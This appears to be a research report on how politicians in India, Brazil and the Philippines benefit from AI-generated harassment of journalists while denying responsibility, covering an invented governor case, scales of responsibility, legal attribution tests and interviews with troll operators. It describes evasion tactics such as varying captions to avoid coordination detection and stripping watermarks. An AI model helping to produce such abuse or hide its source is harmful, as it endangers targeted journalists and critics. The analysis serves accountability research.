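# How Politicians Can Benefit from AI-Generated Harassment and Deny Responsibility: Evidence from India, Brazil and the Philippines

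## What a deniable chain is and who takes part in it

A deniable amplification chain is a series of people and accounts that spreads abuse from its maker to a large audience while allowing the politician who benefits to deny involvement. Journalists, opposition politicians and activists are frequent targets. These chains are older than generative AI, but they now often carry synthetic abuse, meaning harassment that uses images, video, audio or text made or altered with generative AI. India, Brazil and the Philippines are good places to study them because rival camps in each country fight much of their politics on social media, and journalists had described organised online attacks there years before generative AI tools became available. The difficulty everywhere is attribution, which means establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, who made, spread, ordered or endorsed a piece of content.

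### An invented example

The following case is invented, and so is everyone in it.

A journalist in a provincial capital reports that the governor's relatives have won road-building contracts. That evening, a video editor at a small marketing firm feeds two photographs of the journalist from the newspaper's website into a commercial AI video tool. After a few attempts, the editor has a twenty-second clip in which the journalist appears to count cash in a parked car. The editor sends it to whoever runs a fan page, an account that supports the governor without any declared link to the governor's office. The page, which has 300,000 followers and no named owner, posts the clip at nine o'clock.

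By ten, several hundred accounts are reposting the clip with their own captions and tagging the newspaper's advertisers. The marketing firm runs about sixty of them. The rest belong to real supporters of the governor who joined in unasked. Together they form a troll network, a group of accounts, whether paid, organised or self-organised, that attacks chosen targets. The next morning, the head of the party's district youth wing shares the clip with the words "big if true", while the governor posts about a new bridge. Three days later, after the journalist has received death threats, a spokesperson says that the governor deplores fake news, has never heard of the page and cannot control what citizens do on their phones.

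That statement may be entirely true. The firm has a contract for "digital outreach" with a company owned by a party donor, and the contract does not mention the journalist. Several explanations fit these facts, and someone who sees the clip cannot tell which is right. The governor's chief of staff may have phoned the donor and asked for something to be done. The donor may have ordered the clip on their own initiative, hoping for the next road contract. The editor may have made it unasked, to earn money from the views that outrage attracts. Or a rival in the governor's own party may have paid for it, expecting the governor to be blamed.

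### Operator, intermediary, sponsor, beneficiary

The operator is the person or firm that runs the accounts. In the example, the operators are the marketing firm and the owner of the fan page. The sponsor is the person or body that pays for, orders or directs the operator's work. The beneficiary is a politician who gains from the abuse, whether or not they sponsored it. An intermediary is anyone between the politician and the target, including the donor, the youth-wing leader, the reposting supporters and the operators. One person can hold more than one role, so a politician who orders an attack and gains from it is both sponsor and beneficiary.

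A mix of people and organisations does this work. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. They found political campaigns, influencers, troll groups and content farms doing this work, as well as foreign states, which came up only in Taiwan. Content farms, also called content mills, are sets of pages that mass-produce posts for reach, advertising income or political clients. Fear of the law and of losing work restrained people with reputations to protect. The founder of one Indian marketing firm said that nobody would hire him again if colleagues caught him doing something shady. Anonymous operators could rename an account, delete its old posts and sell it. This may explain why the riskiest act in a chain tends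 to fall to an anonymous page, whose owner has the least to lose and is the hardest to connect to a politician.

*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022), a framework written for two European and NATO research centres, treats "who benefits?" as a useful but dangerous question for identifying who is behind an attack, because an operator can design it to look like someone else's. Microsoft's *MTAC Attribution Model for Influence* (2024) also combines context with evidence of how accounts behave to work out who *might* benefit.

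Money is a more ordinary explanation than a false flag. *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines* (Influence Industry Project) cites calculations by the news site Rappler that YouTube influencers earned up to 20,000 pesos a day from videos favouring former president Rodrigo Duterte after his arrest in 2025. In Brazil, an Uber driver named Daniel Cristiano dos Santos created "Dona Maria", an AI-generated elderly woman who berates President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. *Brazil's 2026 Elections Are Its First Real Stress Test for AI Regulation* (Dias, 2026) reports that Santos makes about $200 a month from Instagram and denies any electoral purpose, while three parties in Lula's coalition call the profile a deliberate propaganda tool. Lula's opponent stood to gain from the videos whichever side is right.

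Operators also change customers. One person told Daepp and colleagues that she hired an operation to post friendly comments, then discovered that the same accounts had earlier posted for the party she opposed. Anyone inferring the sponsor from the accounts' history would have named the wrong party.

None of this clears a politician who benefits. A governor would issue the same denial whether they had ordered the clip or knew nothing about it, so distinguishing the two cases requires evidence of a payment or an instruction, or a witness. There are also several degrees of responsibility between ordering abuse and tolerating it.

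### What generative AI changes at each link

AI cuts costs most at the first link of the chain. Santos works alone with Google's Gemini and Flow and pays about $4 per video, one of which passed 8 million views. A similar staged clip would once have needed a performer, a camera and an editor. Daepp and colleagues note, however, that crude editing could often produce convincing fakes already. They see the gains from AI in making posts harder to detect, turning text into video, and working across languages. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant from northern India, told them that having staff translate with ChatGPT had made it possible to take on work anywhere in the country.

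The evidence on realism is mixed. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 36 clips, half of them real, and were right 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised as fake only 43% of the clips that a tool had generated from a text prompt, but 79% of those it had animated from a still image. For abuse of a named person, the 79% figure probably matters more, since the maker will usually start from a photograph. However, participants knew that some clips were fake, whereas a person scrolling through a feed gets no such warning. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a far larger test, in which reviewers were right in 60.3% of their judgments on generated videos, though they could also answer "uncertain".

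Abusive images do not need to look real to do harm. Indian creators told Daepp and colleagues that they often made the use of AI obvious to lower their legal and reputational risk. Shrivastav said the intended audience of one cartoonish image, which flattered a candidate, "do not care whether the image is real". The same applies to what the researchers call "deep roasts", openly fake mockery of an opponent. A journalist shown to thousands of strangers in a degrading cartoon has been abused even if nobody believes the picture. The interviews may understate how common hidden fakes are, because creators who agree to talk to researchers are probably more scrupulous than those who refuse.

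Further along the chain, AI makes coordinated posts harder to recognise. Troll accounts used to paste the same sentence hundreds of times, and readers and software learned to spot the repetition. An Indian influencer told the same researchers that ChatGPT supplied more varied captions than a hired writer could, and that without variety people would recognise a sponsored campaign. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes a further step, "cyborg propaganda". An organiser sends out one instruction, software turns it within moments into thousands of messages, each in the style of a particular supporter, and the supporters post them under their own names. Each extra version costs almost nothing. The paper is conceptual and relies partly on vendors' advertising, but it also draws on leaked documents from a Chinese firm and reporting about a product with clients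 in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

It is less clear how far this reduces the number of people involved. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) describes how AI agents could run many personas across platforms with minimal human oversight. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes such swarms from a lower level, at which human operators use AI to write, translate and vary their messages. The operators Daepp and colleagues observed in India in 2024 worked at the lower level and still paid people to post because labour was cheap. In the Philippines, the Influence Industry Project found that campaigns had slid back towards generic copy-and-paste messages by the 2025 midterm elections. Facebook's progress in catching coordinated accounts had stalled by then, which would have given operators less reason to disguise repetition.

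AI changes the official's part in the chain least, since denying involvement was always easy, but it does supply new excuses. A party figure who shared a fake can say that it looked real, or that it was plainly a joke. An official embarrassed by a genuine recording can call it AI-generated, and some of the public will be ready to agree. In the crisis-footage test, reviewers marked real videos as generated in 22.8% of judgments. Using real supporters also helps officials deny responsibility. Kunst and colleagues argue that people who post an organiser's messages under their own names fall outside coordinated inauthentic behaviour as Meta now enforces it. Meta uses that term for accounts that work together and mislead others about who they are, and its focus has narrowed over the years to "adversarial threat actors".

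Commercial AI services make operators easier to trace. They keep a record of the user's account, prompts and usually a means of payment, whereas editing a photograph on a laptop leaves no record with anyone. In June 2025 OpenAI traced AI-written comments supporting the Philippine president to a public relations firm, according to the Influence Industry Project. Such records lead to the operator, but they include the sponsor's name only if the operator typed it. Some tools also attach a provenance mark, which is a label, watermark or metadata showing that a file came from a particular AI tool. But Santos's paid courses include a lesson on removing watermarks, according to a report by the fact-checking agency Lupa that Dias cites. An operator who runs a downloadable model on their own computer leaves no record with any AI company.

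### The political background in three countries

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, has governed India since 2014. Its IT cell, a digital campaign unit, dates from 2007. Amit Malviya led it from 2015 until August 2026, when Deepak Mhaskey took over. The BJP's main national rival, the Indian National Congress, has a social media department, which Supriya Shrinate has chaired since 2022. Volunteers and sympathisers who hold no office often surround such units. *The Digital Mob and Its Enablers* (Di Meco, 2023), which covers practices that mostly predate generative AI, describes Indian parties using formal and informal networks to amplify their messages and silence critics. Some participants volunteer, and parties or communication agencies pay others. An abusive post from such a network may therefore come from an employee, a contractor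 or an enthusiast, and a reader cannot tell which.

Brazil's main political divide is between Lula's Workers' Party, with its allies on the left and centre, and the right-wing camp of Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022. Bolsonaro lost to Lula by less than two percentage points in 2022 and later received a 27-year sentence over a plot to overturn the result; he denies wrongdoing. His son Flávio ran in his place in October 2026 and lost with 48.2% of the vote. PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) reports that Flávio refused to concede and asked for the result to be annulled, after chaos at some polling places. Online supporters of both camps make political content with AI. Large pro-Lula pages made their own version of Dona Maria, who regrets believing in Bolsonaro, though one of her videos had only about 2,000 likes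 by May 2026.

The Marcos and Duterte camps in the Philippines were allies until recently. Ferdinand Marcos Jr. won the presidency in 2022 with Sara Duterte, daughter of the outgoing president Rodrigo Duterte, as his vice president. The alliance then collapsed, and the influencers who had promoted it split too. In March 2025 the Marcos government arrested Rodrigo Duterte and sent him to the International Criminal Court, where he is contesting charges of crimes against humanity over his war on drugs. Two months later each camp won five of the twelve contested Senate seats, and a liberal opposition critical of both won the other two. Sara Duterte is now fighting an impeachment case that could bar her from the 2028 presidential race. She testified on 4 December 2026, and the Senate has set its vote for 17 December, according to Garcia (2026), in *Disyembre 17, botohan sa VP Sara impeachment*.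 Because the two families shared supporters so recently, an influencer's old posts are not a reliable way to tell who is behind the new ones.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Pamment and Smith sort evidence by type (technical traces, account behaviour, political context) and by who holds it (the public, private companies or intelligence services). They note that few analysts can get access to all of it. Of the 59 published investigations they reviewed, 26 only cited someone else's attribution. The investigations most often blamed actors in Russia, with Iran a distant second. In domestic politics, the suspected sponsor may be part of the government that controls the intelligence services, so investigators depend more on interviews, company records and courts.

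| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with operators | Motives, working methods and sometimes payments, as the operators describe them | Whether the account is true |
| Officials' public acts | What an official shared, disowned or rewarded | Private orders and payments |
| Collections of abusive content | The content and its targets | Who made it and who paid |
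| Network analysis from outside the platforms | Which accounts posted together, and when | Who runs the accounts, and for whom |
| Platform records | Accounts, logins and advertising payments | Activity elsewhere, and orders given offline |
| AI companies' records | Prompts, outputs and the paying customer | The customer's own client |
| Police, parliamentary and court files | Payments, private messages and sworn testimony about motives | Whatever investigators did not or could not pursue |
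| Experiments | Public reaction: whom people blame in a test scenario | Who was responsible in any real case |

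## Why officials delegate abuse and how responsibility is graded

A governor who wants a journalist to stop reporting could attack the journalist from an official account. Leaving the attack to others gives the governor less control over it but makes responsibility easier to deny. The most developed research on this trade-off concerns armed groups and secret operations, and most of it predates generative AI.

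### What a leader gains and risks by using informal agents

Governments often work with armed groups that they do not officially acknowledge. Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell's *Governments, Informal Links to Militias, and Accountability* counts 218 such relationships in more than 60 countries, including India, between 1981 and 2007. There was no armed conflict in 42% of the country-years with such a relationship, so war alone does not explain the practice.

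They argue that accountability requires citizens or foreign governments to know who was responsible, and some punishment to follow. Using an informal agent makes responsibility harder to establish, because the government can say it does not control the group and outsiders struggle to trace an order back to it. This excuse is therefore most useful where leaders fear punishment and outsiders cannot see clearly. A dictator who fears neither voters nor donors can send the police, while in a full democracy reporters are more likely to find the connection. Weak democracies fall in between. The data fit this reasoning: weak democracies were about three times as likely as strong autocracies to have ties to informal militias, and 1.4 times as likely as strong democracies. Aid from democracies, which may punish repression, made such ties more likely, while aid from autocracies made them less likely.

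Extending this argument from militias to online abuse is an inference, and troll networks lack the armed force and local intelligence that militias offer. But elected officials in India, Brazil and the Philippines also have voters, courts and foreign critics to worry about, so they have a similar reason to keep their distance. Delegation can also save time in both cases. Carey and Mitchell (2016) note that governments can mobilise militias faster than police or soldiers, who have to work through a chain of command. A fan page can likewise post a clip without asking a press office or a lawyer.

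The main drawback of delegating abuse is that agents have aims of their own. According to Carey and colleagues, militias attract violence-prone recruits and rarely train or discipline them properly. A government also risks betrayal, damage to its reputation and failure to get the job done. Online, a network might send a local reporter death threats that win the reporter national support, or attack one of the politician's allies. A content mill funded by advertising earns money from outrage whether or not it helps the client. The politician cannot easily stop any of this without revealing some influence over the network.

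The militia data include only ties that somebody eventually reported, a limit the researchers acknowledge. Ties that stayed secret are missing, so the data cannot be used to calculate how often deniability succeeds.

### Denials that nobody believes

A denial does not have to convince many people. In 2013 a United Nations tribunal acquitted two Serbian security officials, Jovica Stanišić and Franko Simatović, over crimes by paramilitary groups in the Yugoslav wars. The judges found that the men had aided the groups but saw no proof beyond reasonable doubt that they had planned or ordered the crimes. Carey and colleagues cite the acquittal as a case in which a flimsy denial was enough, but a retrial convicted both men in 2021.

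Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, found the same pattern in the history of covert action. The phrase "plausible deniability" blurs the difference between whether people can see who is behind an operation and whether the sponsor admits it. Many operations that historians count as successes were plainly visible but never acknowledged, which Cormac and Aldrich call "implausible deniability". British officials in the 1960s called an operation "untraceable" if nobody would suspect the government or, at worst, nobody could prove its role. They called it "deniable" if the evidence might point to the government but ministers could still get away with a denial in Parliament.

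An open secret can be more useful than a real one because it sends a message. In 2007 Israel struck a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria and did not admit it. The strike could deter Iran only if Iran knew Israel was responsible. Open secrets can also please voters. President Kennedy's approval rating rose to 82% after the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, apparently because the attempt made him look decisive. Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, argues that covert action mainly serves to support stories about threats that matter to the audiences who give leaders their power.

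Harassment works in a similar way. The clip of the journalist counting cash is more frightening if the journalist believes that the governor is behind it. Other reporters may draw the same conclusion and choose safer subjects, while supporters enjoy watching the governor's critics suffer. The governor's denial then only has to avoid giving a prosecutor, a court or a coalition partner the admission they would need. Some leaders barely bother to deny involvement. Rafael Correa, then president of Ecuador, said in 2015 that if critics sent out an insulting tweet, "we will send 10,000 tweets calling you a coward". Experiments can test whether voters blame a politician less when others carry out the attack.

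Cormac and Aldrich describe how rumours of a hidden hand multiply until people see it everywhere. During the insurgency in Iraq, for example, some Iraqis believed that the CIA was flying in suicide bombers. A politician known for tacitly encouraging trolls will probably be blamed for some attacks that the politician had nothing to do with, and investigators risk making the same mistake.

### Four categories of responsibility

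Nyst and Monaco's *State-Sponsored Trolling* (2018) offers the best-known scale for grading responsibility for online harassment. Nyst and Monaco spent more than eighteen months, from late 2015, studying campaigns against government critics, and published case studies from seven countries, including the Philippines. They argue that policymakers should focus less on who typed the posts than on who is to blame, and they sort campaigns into four categories that often overlap. They say little about what counts as proof, so this report supplies the evidence and denials below by applying their categories to the invented governor.

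In a **state-executed** campaign, the government's own apparatus runs the operation, using volunteers, lightly paid amateurs or professionals. Examples include about 6,000 volunteer "social media representatives" whom the Turkish government trained in Ankara. Nyst and Monaco also put the BJP's IT cell here, citing a 2016 book by the journalist Swati Chaturvedi, which alleged that the cell gave members daily messaging tasks and kept a "hit list" of journalists. Arvind Gupta, a former head of the cell, denied the allegations. Proof in the governor's case would be payroll records for the people running the fan page, log-ins from the governor's press office, or internal messages about the clip. The governor could still say that a junior employee acted without permission.

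In **state-directed or state-coordinated** harassment, officials give instructions or hire a firm, and others carry out the attack. In Venezuela, pro-government channels on the messaging app Telegram told subscribers which hashtags to use, including one against the businessman Lorenzo Mendoza. In Ecuador, an investigation reported that a private company had won a government contract to run a troll centre. To prove direction, an investigator needs a message, contract or witness that connects the official to the particular attack. The governor's chief of staff could admit phoning the donor but claim to have asked only for "a stronger response", and say the fake clip was the marketing firm's idea. Because a vague instruction protects the person who gives it, the investigator also needs to know what was said on the call.

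In **state-incited or -fueled** harassment, the government keeps its distance but starts the attack through signals from officials or well-known allies. When users attacked the Turkish journalist Ceyda Karan, about 5,800 accounts sent 13,723 tweets over three days, with two pro-government media figures at the centre of the activity. Incitement doesn't require a private order, so the evidence is largely public: what the official or ally said, whether the abuse grew afterwards, and whether earlier remarks had the same result. The governor would answer that politicians are entitled to criticise the press. That is a reasonable answer the first time, but a weaker one after several episodes in which a reporter receives threats on the same day the governor names them.

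In **state-leveraged or -endorsed** attacks, officials take advantage of abuse that appears to have started without them. China, for example, cited online anger at a French journalist as a reason not to renew the journalist's visa. Nyst and Monaco also include Modi's Twitter account in this category because it followed at least 26 accounts they describe as known trolls. Amit Malviya, then head of the BJP's IT cell, said in 2017 that a follow from the prime minister was not a character certificate. Endorsement is the easiest category to prove because it is public, but it doesn't show who began the abuse. The governor could deny knowing what else the page had posted or claim to have praised its owner for something else.

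Proving the strongest forms of responsibility requires private records. Public posts alone can usually show incitement or endorsement at most, even if the politician dictated a post's caption. For the same reason, a finding of "endorsed" should not count as a hint that the politician secretly did more.

### A finer scale

Nyst and Monaco adapted their categories from work on cyberattacks. In *Beyond Attribution*, Healey (2012) warned analysts against "attribution fixation", the belief that they cannot assess responsibility until technical forensics identify the attacker, and proposed ten grades of state responsibility instead. The table applies these grades to the governor.

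| Healey's grade | What it would look like in the governor's case | Nearest category in Nyst and Monaco |
|---|---|---|
| State-prohibited | The governor's officials help to identify the page owner and stop the attack | None |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | They try to stop it and fail | None |
| State-ignored | The governor knows who runs the page and does nothing | None, unless the governor also exploits the attack |
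| State-encouraged | The governor urges supporters to "answer" the journalist | Incited |
| State-shaped | The governor's office gives the page some help, but the page chooses its targets | Between incited and directed |
| State-coordinated | The chief of staff suggests what to post and when | Directed |
| State-ordered | The chief of staff tells the marketing firm to attack the journalist | Directed |
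| State-rogue-conducted | A press officer makes the clip against orders | Executed, but without the governor's approval |
| State-executed | The press office makes and posts the clip on instructions | Executed |
| State-integrated | The press office and the marketing firm run the attack together | Executed and directed |

Healey's scale is better suited to clearing people of blame, because some of its grades fit a government that tries to stop an attack, whereas every category in Nyst and Monaco assumes some fault. It also separates an employee who goes rogue from one who follows orders, a distinction on which many denials depend. However, it covers little of what happens after the event, such as praise. Ministers rarely honour hackers for a cyberattack on a power station, but a politician may well reward a popular page.

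Both scales grade the responsibility of states, so they fit party politics poorly. Nyst and Monaco observe that harassment networks often grow out of election campaigns. They report that Rodrigo Duterte admitted paying trolls during his 2016 presidential campaign but denied using them as president. He was a candidate when he paid them, so a scale of state responsibility would not naturally cover the payments. It would also miss an opposition party that hired the same firm for the same kind of attack. It would be fairer to grade what a named politician, or the staff and contractors working for that politician, did, whatever their party.

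### Legal tests of control and adoption

The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, drew up articles on when a state is responsible for an act. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's own, and Article 5 extends this to people whom the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. Under Article 7, their conduct still counts as the state's if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions while acting in their official capacity. A press officer who posts the clip from the governor's official account might therefore make the state responsible even against the governor's wishes.

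Under Article 8, the conduct of private people counts as the state's if they are in fact acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but the International Law Commission explains that it must relate to the specific conduct at issue. The leading case concerned the contras, rebels whom the United States armed and financed against the government of Nicaragua. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that heavy funding and general control did not make the rebels' abuses acts of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the appeals judges in the Tadić case, at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, accepted a looser test of "overall control", under which a state must help plan and supervise military operations, not just provide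 money and equipment. The Commission points out that these judges were deciding which rules of war applied to an individual defendant, not whether a state was responsible.

Under the stricter test, a contract for "digital outreach" would not make the clip the government's act, even if the government had paid the firm directly. The Commission adds that a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that its agents will carry them out unlawfully. The Nicaragua judgment still offers a useful way to apportion blame. The court held the United States responsible for its own planning, direction and support, but did not attribute all the rebels' conduct to it. A politician can likewise be responsible for paying or praising a network without being responsible for every post it produced.

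Under Article 11, private conduct becomes the state's act if, and to the extent that, the state later "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own. After the American embassy in Tehran was seized in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the occupation became an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities had approved it and decided to continue it. Sharing a clip with the words "big if true" falls far short of that standard. Most of the conduct that Nyst and Monaco call endorsement would not meet it either, because the official typically neither acknowledges the attack as the government's nor adopts it.

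These tests fit party workers and supporters poorly. The head of a youth wing is not a state organ just because the party governs, and the law gives the owner of a fan page no governmental authority. That leaves proof that the state instructed or controlled them, which is hard to find when volunteers know what their leader wants without being told. The rules also make it safer to delegate abuse to the party than to state employees, because a state is responsible for its employees even when they disobey orders, but not for supporters who go beyond their instructions. Opposition parties generally fall outside the tests. The tests determine only whether a state has broken an international obligation, such as a human rights treaty. A politician's personal liability depends on other law, mostly national. The tests are still a good guide to which links between a politician and an attack to look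 for, but a politician may have had a part in an attack that fails them.

### How many people have to keep quiet

Secrets also depend on numbers, and generative AI may change those numbers. The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose that everyone involved in an attack has a 5% chance of talking, and that each decides independently. The chance that a given person stays silent is 0.95, so the chance that all of them do is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each person:

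- With 40 people, 0.95⁴⁰ is about 0.13, or 13%.
- With four people, 0.95⁴ is about 0.81, or 81%.

If each person involved in an attack has an independent 5% chance of revealing it, an attack by four people using AI tools is about six times as likely to stay secret as one by forty writers, editors and commenters. The 5% is invented for illustration, and the chances are probably not independent, since one confession often leads to others and a shared fear can keep a whole office quiet. AI may also not have reduced the number of people that much, since operators in India were still paying people to post in 2024.

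A larger problem is that most of the forty would know about the accounts but not the client. If only the donor, the chief of staff and the firm's owner know who ordered the clip, the chance that all three stay silent is about 86%, whether the firm employs four people or forty. Automation mainly makes it easier to hide that an operation exists, and does much less to protect the sponsor, who was already protected by telling few people.

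Commercial AI services keep logs that can expose an operation much as a witness could. If a log has a 50% chance of coming to light, the chance that a four-person operation stays hidden falls from 81% to about 41%, which is still about three times the chance for forty people without a log. If the log were certain to come out, having fewer staff would not help keep the operation secret. On balance, AI probably helps careful operators, who leave no such log, to stay hidden and exposes careless ones, while the sponsor's position changes little.

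AI could tempt politicians to give up some of the protection they get from using outsiders. An aide can now make a clip alone in an afternoon, without a firm or donor. Fewer people then know about it, but the work happens inside the politician's own office, where a single log-in record could show that staff, rather than a supporter, made the clip.

### When enthusiasm looks like delegation

A serious objection to the theory of deniable delegation is that it can explain anything a politician does. Politicians have passionate supporters who insult critics without being paid, but someone using the theory can read a governor's comments as incitement, silence as deniability, and a lack of evidence as a sign of skill. This reasoning can never clear anyone, and people tend to apply it to the party they already dislike.

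*Honing Cyber Attribution*, a paper on state-backed hacking, sets out how to judge whether conditions make a state likely to delegate an attack, as a check on false positives from technical evidence. To illustrate why such a check is needed, suppose that one in ten online pile-ons against journalists has a sponsor, and that bursts of near-simultaneous posting occur in 80% of sponsored attacks and 20% of spontaneous ones, since fans react to the same news at the same time. Out of 100 pile-ons, eight sponsored and eighteen spontaneous ones would show the pattern, so an investigator who finds it should put the chance of a sponsor at about 31%. That is about three times the starting figure, but the pile-on is still more likely to be spontaneous.

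The most useful evidence of sponsorship is the kind that supporters acting on their own would rarely produce. Payments and briefing documents are the clearest examples. Others are accounts that post a clip before the page that supposedly started it, attacks that use private information held by a government office, and accounts that fall silent when a contract ends. Spontaneous abuse tends to be messier, often starting in several places at once, shifting to other targets and embarrassing the politician it is meant to help. But coordination alone does not prove that a sponsor exists, because fans can organise themselves in a group chat. A firm can also hide its work by imitating spontaneous abuse.

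A politician's response to abuse can provide a little more evidence of control. Suppose that the governor names the page and asks supporters to leave the journalist alone. If the abuse continues for weeks, the governor probably does not control it, although a half-hearted appeal might be meant to give that impression. If hundreds of accounts stop within the hour, someone may have passed on an order, or the supporters may have listened to the appeal. Either way, the governor had the influence to stop the abuse, and would find it harder to claim otherwise the next time.

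## What the people who run the networks say

The people who run abusive accounts usually know whether anyone paid them or told them whom to attack, but researchers rarely ask them. *Chasing the Wind* (Lanuza, Sanchez and Berizo, 2026) cites a review of 1,041 journal articles on disinformation, only 6.5% of which used interviews or focus groups. Some of the most detailed interviews come from the Philippines, though most predate generative AI.

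### How researchers reached the operators

For *Architects of Networked Disinformation* (2018), Ong and Cabañes interviewed 20 people who had worked on digital political campaigns in the Philippines. They spent a year from December 2016 looking for "digital sweatshops" that did political work for clients at home or abroad. They found no evidence of any, but met advertising executives who ran political operations on the side.

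Ong and Cabañes started with personal contacts in advertising who had worked on the 2016 elections, and those managers introduced them to junior staff. This method, called snowball sampling, reaches people who would never answer an advertisement, but it probably made the trade look more organised than it is, because people who abuse journalists alone and for free have no manager to introduce them. The researchers also followed more than 20 Facebook groups, pages and Twitter accounts, both for and against Rodrigo Duterte. Some informants shared the passwords to their fake accounts, so the researchers could compare what people said with what they had posted.

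They describe a hierarchy with three levels:

| Level | People interviewed | What they get | How they justify the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising and public relations strategists | 6 | Consultancy income on top of an agency job | It is a game, or like a television drama |
| Anonymous influencers with 50,000 to 2 million followers | 5 | Pay that rises with likes and shares, plus prizes such as a new iPhone | They do the same for brands and celebrities |
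| Fake-account operators | 9 | A daily rate, or nothing beyond their normal salary | They need the money, or someone talked them into it |

Most of the fake-account operators they met worked in politicians' own offices. They had not yet formally interviewed the workers who come closest to the popular idea of a paid troll: freelancers who earn a daily rate for a set number of comments, and people in call-centre-style offices. Journalists have reported on some of these workers. Ross Tapsell, who studied paid trolling in the province of Cebu, told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that some trolls were offered $1 a post. A troll called "Sharon" appears in an *Undercover Asia* report reposted by the AI Incident Database. She was working in a Manila hotel when a colleague introduced her to the trade, and she kept at it because the money helped during the pandemic. Cabañes estimates in the same report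 that 75 to 80% of the money stays with the strategists at the top.

### Who gives the orders

The strategist reports directly to the politician, writes the communications plan, controls the budget and hires the rest of the team. The strategist and client are meant to agree the objectives, but some clients take little interest. A strategist whom Ong and Cabañes call Rachel worked for an experienced politician who was running for president and never scrutinised her draft objectives. "So he just left all of that to me," she said.

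Strategists also protect clients from the details. They say "digital support workers" when they mean paid trolls and "supplemental pages" when they mean fake news sites. According to Ong and Cabañes, clients do not necessarily want to know how a hashtag they paid for went viral. A politician who sponsors such a campaign may truthfully say that they never saw a fake account. Someone who obtained the paperwork might find only a schedule of messages in marketing jargon.

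Other clients know more. A strategist called Grace won one politician as a client by telling him to go online at six in the evening, and the two of them watched as her influencers made a hashtag trend worldwide. He could hardly deny knowing that the popularity was manufactured, but he could still deny knowing that the accounts abused people.

The Los Angeles Times reported that campaigns most often use separate contractors, so that the candidate has "no fingerprints on the weapon". Ong and Cabañes (2019), in *Politics and Profit in the Fake News Factory*, likewise found that spreading the work among loosely connected people gave clients and strategists "a level of plausible deniability". Campaigns also hire agencies because they know how to make things popular, so politicians who use them aren't always trying to hide, though they still get the protection.

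### How pay can produce abuse that nobody ordered

Strategists want influencers to stay on message and reach many people, and these goals conflict. The strategists write the core message, choose the hashtag and set the time. Georgina, an influencer who manages others, then has a team of ten post together. But each influencer has to put the message in their own style, because followers leave when an influencer seems to be a paid stooge.

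The pay scheme pushes that style towards abuse. The influencers who get the most likes and retweets on a project earn the most. Ong and Cabañes found that this led influencers to outdo one another by inventing enemies, declaring a crisis and using shocking language. A campaign can therefore end up with misogynistic posts even if its plan includes none. Strategists sometimes dislike the results. One, called Dom, complained that an influencer had paired her messages for a "squeaky clean" politician with photographs of shirtless celebrities.

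The abuse came from several camps. Anti-Duterte campaigns attacked Mocha Uson, a prominent pro-Duterte blogger, over her past as a sexy performer, and commenters called her the national slut. A pro-Marcos page posted an interview with Leni Robredo, then vice president, under a caption calling her crazy and insane. Users shared the post 28,624 times, and some commenters wished death on Robredo and her three daughters. Ong and Cabañes found this post through their own observation, which does not show that anyone paid for it. They could see only that the surrounding campaign resembled the ones their informants had described.

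A strategist who blames influencers for going too far has a weak excuse, because strategists choose influencers partly for temperament. For attack campaigns, they look for aggressive accounts. Georgina recommended one for mudslinging that was called "Kill Them With Fright" and had a cover photo of a gun pointing at the viewer. In the invented case of the governor, the marketing firm might have paid its editor a bonus for views. Nobody would then have needed to ask for a fake clip of the journalist, but the firm's owner could have predicted something like it.

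### How each level passes on the blame

None of the 20 people called themselves a troll or a producer of fake news. Strategists said they dealt in half-truths, never outright lies. Influencers said the real fake news came from unnamed others or from ordinary supporters. People at all three levels blamed the most hateful attacks on genuine fans rather than professionals like themselves.

This is convenient for them, but it may be partly true. Georgina said that influencers who admired a candidate wrote 30 to 50 posts a day, while those who didn't wrote about five. Some influencers passed work for politicians they disliked to colleagues who were real fans. Payment therefore doesn't prove that an influencer's anger is fake.

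Short contracts also make it easier to feel innocent. Most informants had another job and could treat politics as a sideline. Dom, who supported her family, said that political consulting took up 80% of her but was "not my soul". Rachel preferred online work because it replaced the practice of bribing journalists, which she found corrupt. Each of them saw a small part of the campaign and compared it with something worse. Politicians use deniability with reporters, and the people doing the work seem to rely on it too. However, Ong and Cabañes had told informants that they would not judge them, which may have encouraged excuses as well as honesty.

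### Staff who troll and firms that chase clicks

By 2019 Ong and Cabañes had done more than three years of fieldwork and could compare different kinds of operation. The most common kind they saw was run by a politician's own staff, without an outside firm. The chief of staff ran a few fake Facebook accounts and made office staff do the same, usually for no extra pay. The staff defended their employer, attacked rivals and infiltrated closed groups. Their bosses told them that promotion depended on it, and appealed to the Filipino values of getting along with others and repaying debts.

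A recent graduate called Risa did this work for a mayoral candidate in Metro Manila. Her colleagues gathered hundreds of friends for accounts with sexual profile pictures, while her account had only 20, and the researchers suspected she had sabotaged it. She resigned three months before the election.

Trolling by office staff ties the politician much more closely to the abuse than hiring an agency does. But it leaves no invoice, and a young employee who wants a career in politics has a strong reason to keep quiet. The politician can also say that the chief of staff acted alone. Ong and Cabañes separate this arrangement from state-run propaganda, for which they relied on news reports rather than their own interviews.

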